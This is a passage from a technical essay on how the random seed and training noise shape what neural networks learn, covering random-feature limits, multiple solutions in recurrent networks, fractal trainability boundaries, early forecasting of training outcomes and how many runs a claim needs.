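| Jacot and colleagues | The finished network's answers | Infinitely wide, fully connected layers; a smooth nonlinearity; squared error for the formula above |
| Chizat and colleagues | How close training stays to a linear model | A smooth model with a large output scale and an initial output near zero |
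| Bocchi and colleagues | Escape time and final weights | Squared neurons; infinitely many bell-curve inputs; perpendicular teacher neurons; no errors in the training answers; at least as many student as teacher neurons |
| Schuessler and colleagues | First-order learning time and change in the weights | A large linear network; constant input; $g$ below one; only recurrent weights trained |
| Ger and Barak | The whole learning curve | Rank-one connections with no random matrix; for nonlinear neurons, infinite size and bell-curve weights |

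All five also assume very small training steps. Only the quadratic network learns from one random example at a time, and the noise from this averages out because the network has infinitely many inputs and a tiny learning rate. Training noise therefore doesn't limit these predictions the way it limits predictions for Jordan's image networks.

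## Where does the reservoir model fail for deep trained networks?

A reservoir is easy to analyse because its features stay fixed, its readout has a single best fit, its random weights are independent of the data, and differences between draws of those weights shrink as the reservoir grows. Training a whole network can remove all four properties, although this doesn't always make the result harder to predict.

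### Fixed features can be too expensive

A reservoir or a lazy network can only combine features fixed by its random initialisation. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) prove that this can severely limit a network even when it only has to imitate a single neuron.

They begin with a linear neuron that computes $w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ has length 1 and the $d$ inputs are normally distributed. If we draw $r$ random linear neurons and train only a readout, the combined weights always lie in a random $r$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional weight space. On average, this subspace misses a fraction $1-r/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$, which is half for 100 inputs and 50 random neurons. With 100 random neurons, the subspace fills the whole space. Fixed random features therefore need about $d$ neurons to represent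 a target that one trained neuron can represent.

The cost is far higher if the target neuron has a threshold and computes $[w^*\cdot x+b^*]_+$, where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The imitation is a weighted sum $\sum_i u_i f_i(x)$ of $r$ random features, which may be single neurons or whole deep networks, and training sets only the weights $u_i$. Yehudai and Shamir prove that if the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then

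$$r\cdot\max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c>0$. Either the number of features or the largest readout weight must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs. By contrast, gradient descent can learn the target by training one neuron of the same kind. The existing proofs of this mostly leave out $b^*$, which Yehudai and Shamir don't consider a real obstacle.

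Their argument uses waves, which are functions that rise and fall many times along one direction in the input space. Waves along different random directions are almost uncorrelated, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many of them. If $M$ waves of size 1 are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of any feature of size 1 with them add up to at most 1, so they average at most $1/M$. A feature drawn independently of the target wave's direction will therefore have almost no correlation with the target. Building the target from such features takes an enormous number of them or enormous weights.

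A zigzag wave can also be built from about $6d^2$ threshold neurons with different thresholds. If random features could approximate each of these neurons efficiently, they could also approximate the wave efficiently. Since they can't, there must be at least one neuron that they can't approximate efficiently.

The theorem is about very precise approximation. The target's weight vector has length $d^3$, so with 100 inputs the weighted sum $w^*\cdot x$ is typically around a million, while a squared error of 1/50 corresponds to an error of about 0.14. Random features might still give a good rough approximation, and for smaller target weights the theorem only rules out even smaller errors. The theorem also leaves the constant $c$ unspecified. If $c$ were 0.1, the bound would be meaningless for 100 inputs and about $10^{29}$ for 1,000.

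A version of the theorem covers kernel methods and the features of lazy networks, so the limitation remains even when the hidden weights move a little. The theorem is consistent with the positive results for random reservoirs by Gonon and colleagues, because those results require a very smooth target and the theorem's target has a sharp kink.

### The random part stops being independent

The exponential cost arises because the draw of the features ignores the target. Full training ends this independence at the first step. For a linear neuron with $w^*$ as its target and half the mean squared error as its loss, one step of gradient descent is

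$$w_{n+1} = w_n + \eta\,(w^*-w_n).$$

If $\eta=0.1$, the distance to the target shrinks by 10% per step and falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 steps. Losing the independence makes this outcome more predictable than a reservoir's, because every random draw leads to almost the same neuron.

Larger networks usually keep some trace of their random initialisation, and what they learn depends on it. Schuessler and colleagues showed this with a shuffling test on recurrent networks, whose learned changes stopped working when combined with a different random matrix. This dependence also undermines the usual argument for self-averaging, which applies the law of large numbers to independently drawn neurons. Training adjusts all the neurons to the same examples, so they do not stay independent. With the right scaling, mean-field theory can repair the argument.

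When all of a network's weights are trained, their starting values can also affect later learning without affecting current behaviour. If we refit a reservoir's readout to new data, the old readout has no effect on the result. But Ger and Barak built two networks that behaved identically until training began, and then produced different outputs.

### Several solutions to one task

Ridge regression gives a reservoir exactly one best readout. A fully trained recurrent network can have separate solutions that behave differently, even with only two neurons. Suppose a linear network updates its state by $x(t)=W\,x(t-1)$ and has to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. The matrix

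$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

does this by way of (1, 1). The matrix $-W$ also works, by way of (−1, −1). But if both networks run for one more step, $W$ leads to (−1, 0) and $-W$ leads to (1, 0).

Any gradual change from $W$ to $-W$ passes through weights that produce errors. A solution must satisfy $c(a+d)=1$, where $c$ is the lower-left entry and $a$ and $d$ are the diagonal ones. Since $c$ is 1 in $W$ and −1 in $-W$, it must pass through zero, where the condition fails. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed this two-step task and found that gradient descent from random weights reached several branches of solutions separated in this way.

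They also trained 10,000 networks of two tanh neurons each to make the same move in ten units of time. Some came to rest near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it and then decayed to zero. The task has only one example, so the data order can't vary, and the initial weights determine which solution training reaches.

Larger networks also learned different solutions. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on a task in which the network receives a Ready pulse, then a Set pulse, and has to produce a Go pulse after an equal wait. The waits in training lasted 20 to 50 steps. Some networks went through one series of states before Set and a different one after it. Others used the same series for both waits, like a countdown from 50. If Set arrives after 30 steps, when 20 are left, such a network jumps back to the point where 30 are left. If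 Set comes too late, the countdown runs out and the network produces Go before Set arrives.

Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. Activity in ordinary trials predicted a finished network's type better than chance, but often failed to distinguish two common types that differ only after the Go pulse. The type of solution also depended on the network's design, as the most common type among gated networks (GRUs) did not appear in any of the 400.

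### What recurs across runs

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 96 designs and 30 seeds per design. One task was to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, in each of three channels. A typical network stored the $2^3=8$ possible combinations as stable states at the corners of a rough cube, with unstable states in between that guided the network's activity from one corner to another.

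This arrangement of states and transitions was much the same in all designs. The geometry of the activity, such as the exact shape of the cube, varied more, mainly with the type of network and its nonlinear function. But in this task Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only compare networks with the same number of stable and unstable states, so they discarded the others, which made up fewer than 10%. Any networks that found a radically different solution would probably have been among those discarded.

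Turner and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that they tested their networks on unexpected inputs, which can reveal hidden differences. The second is a conjecture that a task leaves less freedom if it requires an informative output at every step instead of a single answer at the end. When they tested one of the tasks from the earlier study, responses to unexpected inputs varied in degree but not in kind.

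Even a solution that recurs in every run may not be the only possible one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity similar to that of earlier networks. These networks solved classic tasks by holding information in changing patterns of activity rather than in stable states. Some did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside the training data. So the usual solution recurs at least partly because ordinary training favours it, and changing the training method could produce a different one.

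In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how variation between trained networks depends on the task and the training. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, stopping each network's training when its error fell to a fixed, low level. They made the tasks harder by, for example, adding channels or making the network remember something for longer. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar internal dynamics and made more similar errors on trials longer than those in training, but their weights were further apart, even after the neurons were reordered to match.

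Stronger feature learning, which moves networks further from the reservoir model, also made their dynamics more similar and their weights less similar, with mixed effects on behaviour. This would make sense if lazy networks keep more of their initial random dynamics, while feature learning replaces these with dynamics that suit the task.

Some parts of a network's solution can be much more reproducible than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms when they received a pulse. The rhythms ranged from slow theta waves (4–7 Hz) to fast gamma waves (30–50 Hz). Training also set how quickly each neuron reacted.

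In nearly all runs, the theta rhythm involved a largely different pattern of neurons from the other three rhythms. The fast rhythms depended on a few quick neurons. In the median network, holding the quickest 10% of neurons at their average activity removed essentially all of the gamma rhythm, whereas doing the same to the slowest 10% left 96% of its power.

However, the runs differed in whether gamma shared its neurons with beta, the next fastest rhythm (14–29 Hz). The correlation between the two patterns of activity ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. Networks whose neurons were quicker overall tended to share less, but the relationship was weak ($p=0.048$), and one can measure the speeds only after training.

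### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is a clearer example of networks reaching the same answers by different mechanisms. In the method called the Clock, which Zhong and Andreas's random transformers also use, the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some trained networks use a different method, which it calls the Pizza.

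The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction, and that of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, since $7+11=18$ and $18-12=6$. The line through the centre and the midpoint therefore gives the sum. The method fails for 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre. A network can avoid this by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each, so that a pair opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another.

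The method networks used changed abruptly as the researchers varied network width and attention strength. The method therefore depends on the designer's settings as well as the random draw. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel.

The difference between Clock and Pizza networks may be less fundamental than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, although the details vary, both carry out the same abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results.

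The different methods also matter less here than in the timing task. A network that adds two numbers modulo 59 has only $59^2=3{,}481$ possible inputs, so two networks that get them all right behave identically. Language models can't be tested on every possible input, so two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on all the tests may still produce different outputs elsewhere.

### Do larger networks agree more?

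In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger networks were more similar to one another in their weights, dynamics and behaviour. Laziness is unlikely to explain this, because wider networks are usually lazier and lazier networks had less similar dynamics. But the experiments used small networks on simple tasks, and they measured differences in behaviour by the spread in the size of the errors, so two networks that made different mistakes of the same size would count as behaving alike.

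A choice between distinct solutions doesn't have to average out as a network grows. Let $\rho$ measure how strongly the network leans towards solution A ($\rho=1$) or solution B ($\rho=-1$), and suppose that training amplifies any preference according to

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\rho\,(1-\rho^2).$$

If the initial $\rho$ is an average over $m$ random neurons and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt m$, a wider network starts closer to zero. But zero is unstable, so training still ends at 1 or −1, though it takes longer in a wider network. If the random weights are not biased towards either side on average, half the runs end with A and half with B at any width.

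A small systematic preference changes this. Suppose the architecture and the data give A a head start of 0.05 in every run. With 100 neurons, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it outweighs the head start in about 31% of runs, which reach B instead. With 10,000 neurons, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the share falls to about 3 in 10 million. So in this model, greater width makes runs more likely to reach the same solution if something other than chance favours one.

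It's hard to know in advance which case applies to a real task. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, some of the larger networks learned the correct rule perfectly while others learned the wrong one. The sudden changes between Clock and Pizza show that wide networks may tend to learn a different solution from narrow ones. Even if all the small networks in an experiment behave alike, larger ones may behave differently.

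### Forecasting from the settings

One might at least hope to predict whether training will work at all from settings such as the learning rate. This is easy for a reservoir. If we fit the readout by gradient descent instead of solving for it directly, each step multiplies every component of the error by

$$1-\eta\lambda,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss for that component. Training converges if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If this is 4, every learning rate below 0.5 works and every one above it makes the error explode.

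The boundary is far more complicated when every layer is trained. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained small networks with many combinations of settings, such as separate learning rates for two layers, and mapped which combinations succeeded. The boundary between success and failure was fractal, with new detail at every magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that these networks had 16 hidden neurons and were trained on 272 examples, and that transformers have fractal-like boundaries too.

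A fractal boundary limits what we gain from knowing the settings more precisely. If we know two settings to within $\epsilon$, the outcome is uncertain in a strip around the boundary. The area of this strip shrinks as $\epsilon^{2-D}$, where $D$ is the boundary's dimension. A smooth curve has dimension 1, while Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. The table shows how much the uncertain area shrinks when we know the settings ten times more precisely.

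| Dimension of the boundary | Uncertain area shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 (smooth curve) | 10 |
| 1.17 | 6.8 |
| 1.55 | 2.8 |
| 1.98 | 1.05 |

At a dimension of 1.98, we would need about $10^{15}$ times more precision to halve the uncertain area.

*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that this kind of boundary can arise without a large network, just by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function. The boundary became fractal when the ripple was strong enough that the loss was no longer a single bowl, the shape that makes a reservoir's readout easy to fit.

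The result has limited bearing on practice, because far from the boundary it is easy to predict whether training will succeed. The experiments also varied the settings rather than the random draw, and they recorded only whether training converged, not which solution it found. But they rule out a simple formula for the exact edge of stability, even in a network with 272 weights.

### Where the analogy holds

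The reservoir model describes some trained networks well. Yehudai and Shamir explain that earlier researchers used it to prove that large networks can learn. One approach trains only the hidden weights of threshold neurons. If these weights move little enough, few neurons switch between on and off for any training input, so the network acts like a linear model in which the random pattern of on and off neurons is fixed. Another approach trains every layer but limits the learning rate and the number of steps, so the hidden layers stay close to their random initial weights.

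Yehudai and Shamir give a proof of the second kind for networks with one hidden layer. They show that, at some point during training, the network's expected loss is almost as low as that of the best readout with small weights on the initial random features. But their formula for the width that guarantees this requires more than $10^{100}$ neurons to learn quadratic functions of ten inputs. Narrower networks can also be lazy, but the lazy image networks that Chizat and colleagues trained were much less accurate than ordinary ones.

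The reservoir model applies best when only the last layer of a pretrained network is trained. As in a reservoir, the features are fixed, and with a suitable penalty on the readout weights there is one best fit. But the features come from pretraining instead of a random draw, so they keep any quirks of the pretraining run. Fitting a readout twice to the same pretrained network and the same data will give the same result, but readouts on two separately pretrained networks may behave quite differently.

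Fine-tuning all the weights may also be close to linear if the weights change only a little. The features are then the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, measured at the pretrained values. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are much less sensitive to small disturbances, which makes this plausible in some cases. It can't be true in general, because McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs behaved so differently from one another.

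### How to check

The table lists some practical ways to test the reservoir model on a particular network without knowing in advance whether the theory applies. In a lazy network, the "initial features" are the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, taken at the starting weights.

| Check | Result if the model applies | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a linear readout to the initial features | Nearly the same answers as full training | Much lower accuracy than full training |
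| Compute the straight-line approximation of the output at the final weights | Nearly the same outputs as the real network | Clearly different outputs |
| Average the weights of two runs from the same start | A loss no higher than the average of the two | A loss barrier between the runs |
| Change one starting weight by 0.1% | Much less disagreement than a new seed causes | As much disagreement as a new seed causes |
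| Train many seeds at several widths | Differences in output roughly halve when the width quadruples | Separate groups of runs that remain at every width |

The readout and straight-line approximation checks take the least compute because they require only one fully trained network. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers clearly failed the readout check on modular addition, and Jordan's image networks failed the check that changes a starting weight.

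It's best to run these checks on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. Turner and colleagues' timing networks gave the same answers on the training intervals but very different ones when the Set pulse came late.

Neither the distance the weights have moved nor the similarity of a network's internal activity before and after training reliably shows whether training changed the features. In a recurrent network, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Using a standard measure of similarity, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that trained networks could resemble untrained ones more closely than they resembled trained networks with a different nonlinear function. High similarity to the untrained network is therefore not enough to show that training left the features alone.

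## Can the outcome of a run be forecast early?

A forecast saves compute only if it comes well before the end of training. The forecast that requires the least compute would use only the random initial weights. For Jordan's image networks, even a nearly exact copy of these weights barely helps predict individual answers. But the weights might still help predict coarser properties, such as which connections the network will need or whether training will have problems.

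### Reading the weights before training

Methods for pruning at initialisation score every connection in an untrained network, remove the connections with the lowest scores and train the rest. SNIP computes the slope $g$ of the loss with respect to each weight $w$ on some training examples, and scores the connection by $|gw|$, a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. SynFlow uses no data and scores a connection by the strength of the paths that run through it. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights.

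In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested whether such methods identify special weights. They shuffled each method's choices within every layer, so that the layer lost the same number of connections but at random positions. In another test, they kept the chosen connections and drew new starting values for them. Neither change lowered accuracy for any of the four methods tested. The scores are therefore useful for deciding how much to remove from each layer, but it hardly matters which weights in the layer are removed.

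Magnitude pruning shows how a score can contain this information. Suppose the neurons in one layer have 100 inputs and those in another have 400. With the common variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the first layer and 0.07 in the second. Removing every weight with a magnitude below 0.1 then removes 52% of the connections in the first layer and 84% in the second, for practically any draw. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer a variance of 1, magnitude pruning removed the same share from each layer and became equivalent to random pruning. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling and redrawing barely change the distribution of the remaining weights, which fits this explanation.

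On the image network VGG-16, magnitude pruning after training could remove 93.1% of the weights without reducing accuracy, compared with 59% for the best methods at initialisation and 20% for random removal. Shuffling or redrawing harms networks pruned after training, unlike those pruned at initialisation. SNIP and SynFlow also become sensitive to both changes when applied later in training, so information about particular weights seems to build up as the network learns. These experiments cover only four methods and only image networks, so another method might still find useful information in the initial weights.

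Researchers who search for good architectures use similar scores to avoid training every candidate. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) describes these "zero-cost" scores as statistics of the gradients from a single batch, used to rank untrained architectures. Ranking random initialisations of a single architecture would be much harder, because a score that adds up contributions from a huge number of weights changes little from one initialisation to the next. In Jordan's long runs, the true accuracy also hardly varied between seeds, so there was almost no difference to predict.

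### Fifty pretraining runs

If the random draw reveals so little about how a run will end, the early part of training may reveal more. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of language model runs in which to look for early signs. It adds nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to the Pythia family, which originally had one run at each size. This makes 45 new runs and 50 in total. Each run takes 143,000 steps and has 154 saved checkpoints.

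Most runs developed similarly. At every size, the models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000 and learned the most between steps 1,000 and 100,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity. The accuracy of these classifiers followed nearly the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99.

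Individual answers were less consistent. To compare two seeds, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_c$ is the share one would expect from chance alone. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because all the models were still choosing the same wrong default answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The remaining 93% of training made the models better without making them agree more.

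Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, meaning that their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, the same two runs that had sudden jumps in training loss and stood out in KL divergence.

### Maps of a training run

Van der Wal and colleagues then looked for earlier signs of trouble with a method that Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. It describes each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model then treats training as a series of jumps between a few states that nobody observes directly. If $s_t$ is the state at checkpoint $t$ and $z_t$ the list of statistics, the model assumes

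$$P(s_t = k \mid s_{t-1} = j) = A_{jk}, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k) \ \text{ when } s_t = k.$$

Each state has its own typical statistics, and the table $A$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. An algorithm estimates both from many runs and assigns a state to every checkpoint, which gives a map of the routes that training can take.

Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several tasks. On modular addition, some runs went straight from the initial state to the final one, while others made a detour and took thousands of epochs longer. Runs of a standard image network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, all followed the same route. But when they removed two features that stabilise training, batch normalisation and residual connections, runs split between a fast and a slow route as soon as they left the initial state. Most took the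 fast route and converged after 3,530 steps on average, while twelve took the slow route and averaged 7,260 steps. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches removed the detours on modular addition and made training about 30 times faster. So the seed matters most in unstable designs, where its effect can be visible early.

Hu and colleagues also used the share of time a run spent in each state to predict when it converged. The prediction explained 97.7% of the variation on modular addition and 90.5% for the destabilised image network, but only 9.4% for the ordinary one. They point out that these figures are not forecasts, because the shares come from the whole run. For example, if every run has 100 checkpoints and converges when it enters the last state, a run that spent 70% of its time there must have converged at checkpoint 30. They held back 20% of the runs, but used them to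 choose the number of states.

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to final accuracy, using five states and ten runs per size:

| Model size (million parameters) | Variation in final accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| 14 | 75% |
| 31 | 64% |
| 70 | 41% |
| 160 | 3% |
| 410 | 99% |

With only ten runs, most of these figures mean little. The five shares add up to one, so only four are free to vary, and four random predictors would explain $4/9$, or 44%, of the variation on average. The 99% is much higher, but it depends largely on one bad run. The paper lists what appears to be each seed's fitted score. Seed 4 has −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57 and the other eight are between 0.29 and 0.49, so seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the variation.

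With states learned from the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models, the regression explained 96 to 97% of the variation in final scores among the ten runs of the largest model. With states from the smallest model, it explained only 18%. The regression was fitted to those same ten scores, so this analysis didn't test whether the method could forecast the score of a new run.

The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell, entering one state too early and never reaching the next. However, when van der Wal and colleagues used only part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, so stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of the compute. They also standardised each statistic across the ten seeds, which a developer with a single run can't do. Watching for jumps in the loss requires no other runs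 and would have flagged the same two seeds.

### Forecasts tested on new runs

Some newer studies test their forecasts on runs that were not used to develop them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when a small language model will form induction heads. These depend on a simpler part, the previous-token head, which forms earlier and passes information about each token to the next position. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

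The runs formed previous-token heads in almost the same order as they later acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The formation of these heads gave a median warning of 975 steps. A simple baseline, the step at which training loss falls below a threshold, had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning. In all 15 runs held back for testing, induction appeared within a predicted interval 300 steps wide. Without the warning, an interval covering all 30 runs would be almost six times as wide. Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. Its predictions were right for all ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

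Howe tried to break the rule and found that it can give false alarms. In a language where knowing the previous token is useful in itself, the previous-token head also formed in ten networks that could not learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Adding a requirement for an early sign of copying behaviour removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between warning and event. The warning usually came about 84% of the way to the event, so it isn't very early. The method also requires researchers to know what precedes an ability. It predicts when the ability will appear in runs that nearly all acquire it, but not which of several behaviours a run will learn.

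Forecasts have been less reliable for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to solve new ones. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports an alarm that came a median of 574 steps before grokking on new seeds. But only five of those runs grokked, and the 95% interval for the median was −226 to 2,426 steps, so the typical alarm might come after grokking. The same rule raised no alarm in another set of 16 runs, five of which grokked. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) estimates two constants from nine runs with one set of hyperparameters, then predicts the delay under other settings from a quantity measured early in training.

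Naik and colleagues predicted final accuracy in 23,788 short runs of image networks. Their predictions, based on the training settings and the first five of 15 epochs, explained 92 to 99% of the variation in final accuracy among held-out configurations. Adding statistics about gradients and weights to the loss and accuracy curves always improved the predictions, by amounts ranging from negligible to substantial.

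These runs differed in learning rate, batch size and other settings, and many failed badly, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across settings, a forecast that explains 99% of the variation still has a typical error of

$$10\sqrt{1-0.99} = 1 \text{ point}.$$

The standard deviation between seeds in Jordan's 16-epoch runs was only 0.19 points, so a forecast that is excellent at spotting bad settings can still be useless for choosing between two seeds.

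One can also try to predict a new run from earlier runs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares the problems on which language models improved after separate post-training runs from the same base model. The median correlation between the improvements in two runs was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for the other. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, but earlier runs still predicted the improvements better than the best signal from the base model did. Much of what a new run learns may therefore be predictable from earlier runs but not from its starting weights.

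### How long individual answers stay open

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how late in training a tiny disturbance can still change a language model's predictions. They trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps, copied it at ten checkpoints and disturbed each copy slightly before continuing with the same data. A disturbance of size $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 made the copies prefer different next tokens in about 27% of cases after another 1,000 steps. The same disturbance at step 4,000 made them differ in only 1 to 1.5% of cases. The average loss hardly changed in either case.

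Many individual predictions were therefore still undecided 40% of the way through training, although the loss was already predictable. The sensitive period also varied with the seed. Of the few checkpoints tested, the most sensitive was step 2,000 for one seed, 1,500 for another and 3,500 for a third. Disturbing only the optimiser's running averages of past gradients had a similar effect, so a forecaster would need to know these averages as well as the weights.

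Liu and colleagues propose a score that identifies sensitive checkpoints without further training. That could show when a forecast is worth attempting, but three seeds are too few to establish how reliable the score is. The effect was also much smaller in OLMo-1B, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the copies disagreed in 2.3% of cases after 1,000 steps.

### How many runs a claim needs

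Where forecasts fail, researchers have to repeat the training. How often depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it appears in a share $q$ of runs, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a behaviour appears in 10% of runs, the probability that it appears in none of five runs is $0.9^5$, or 59%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires $n \ge \ln 0.05/\ln 0.9 \approx 28.4$, so 29 runs.

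| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Seeing a behaviour once takes fewer runs than measuring how common it is. Two of the ten runs of the largest PolyPythias model were outliers, which is compatible with a true outlier rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If a new training method raised the rate of some behaviour from 10% to 30%, an experiment would need about 60 runs with the old method and 60 with the new one to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

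Single runs can also suggest effects that don't exist. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three such cases from its own experiments. Single runs seemed to show that a model could hit a hard limit on what it learns, that changing the number of processor threads could switch grokking on or off, and that graphics processors suppressed it. All three effects disappeared with many seeds. The paper therefore reports how often networks grok across at least ten seeds.

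Such caution was rare in Bethard's survey of 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021. In 24, the researchers used one fixed seed. In another 24, they compared methods by varying only the seed, which he also considers risky because other settings affect the comparison. He recommends tuning the seed like any other setting when looking for the best model, though this helps only if some runs really are better than others.

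### When there is only one run

Tests of a single model can't show whether its good behaviour and serious faults came from the training method or from luck. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, training again with a new seed will probably remove it, but if it appears in every run, the developer has to change the data or the method.

Repeating the training at a smaller size takes less compute, but it may miss problems that occur only in larger models. None of the 40 PolyPythias runs below 410 million parameters was an outlier. If the risk were the same at every size, the chance that both outliers would be among the ten largest models is

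$$\frac{10\times 9}{50\times 49} \approx 3.7\%.$$

So the risk was probably higher at the largest size, and a developer who tested only the smaller models would have had no warning.

A developer can also copy the large model partway through training and finish training each copy with a different data order and other noise. Finishing five copies made after 80% of training takes as much additional compute as one full run. If a fault appears in some copies but not others, chance late in training must affect whether it appears. If it appears in all five, it may have been settled before the copies were made, but that doesn't show whether another random initialisation would have led to the same fault.
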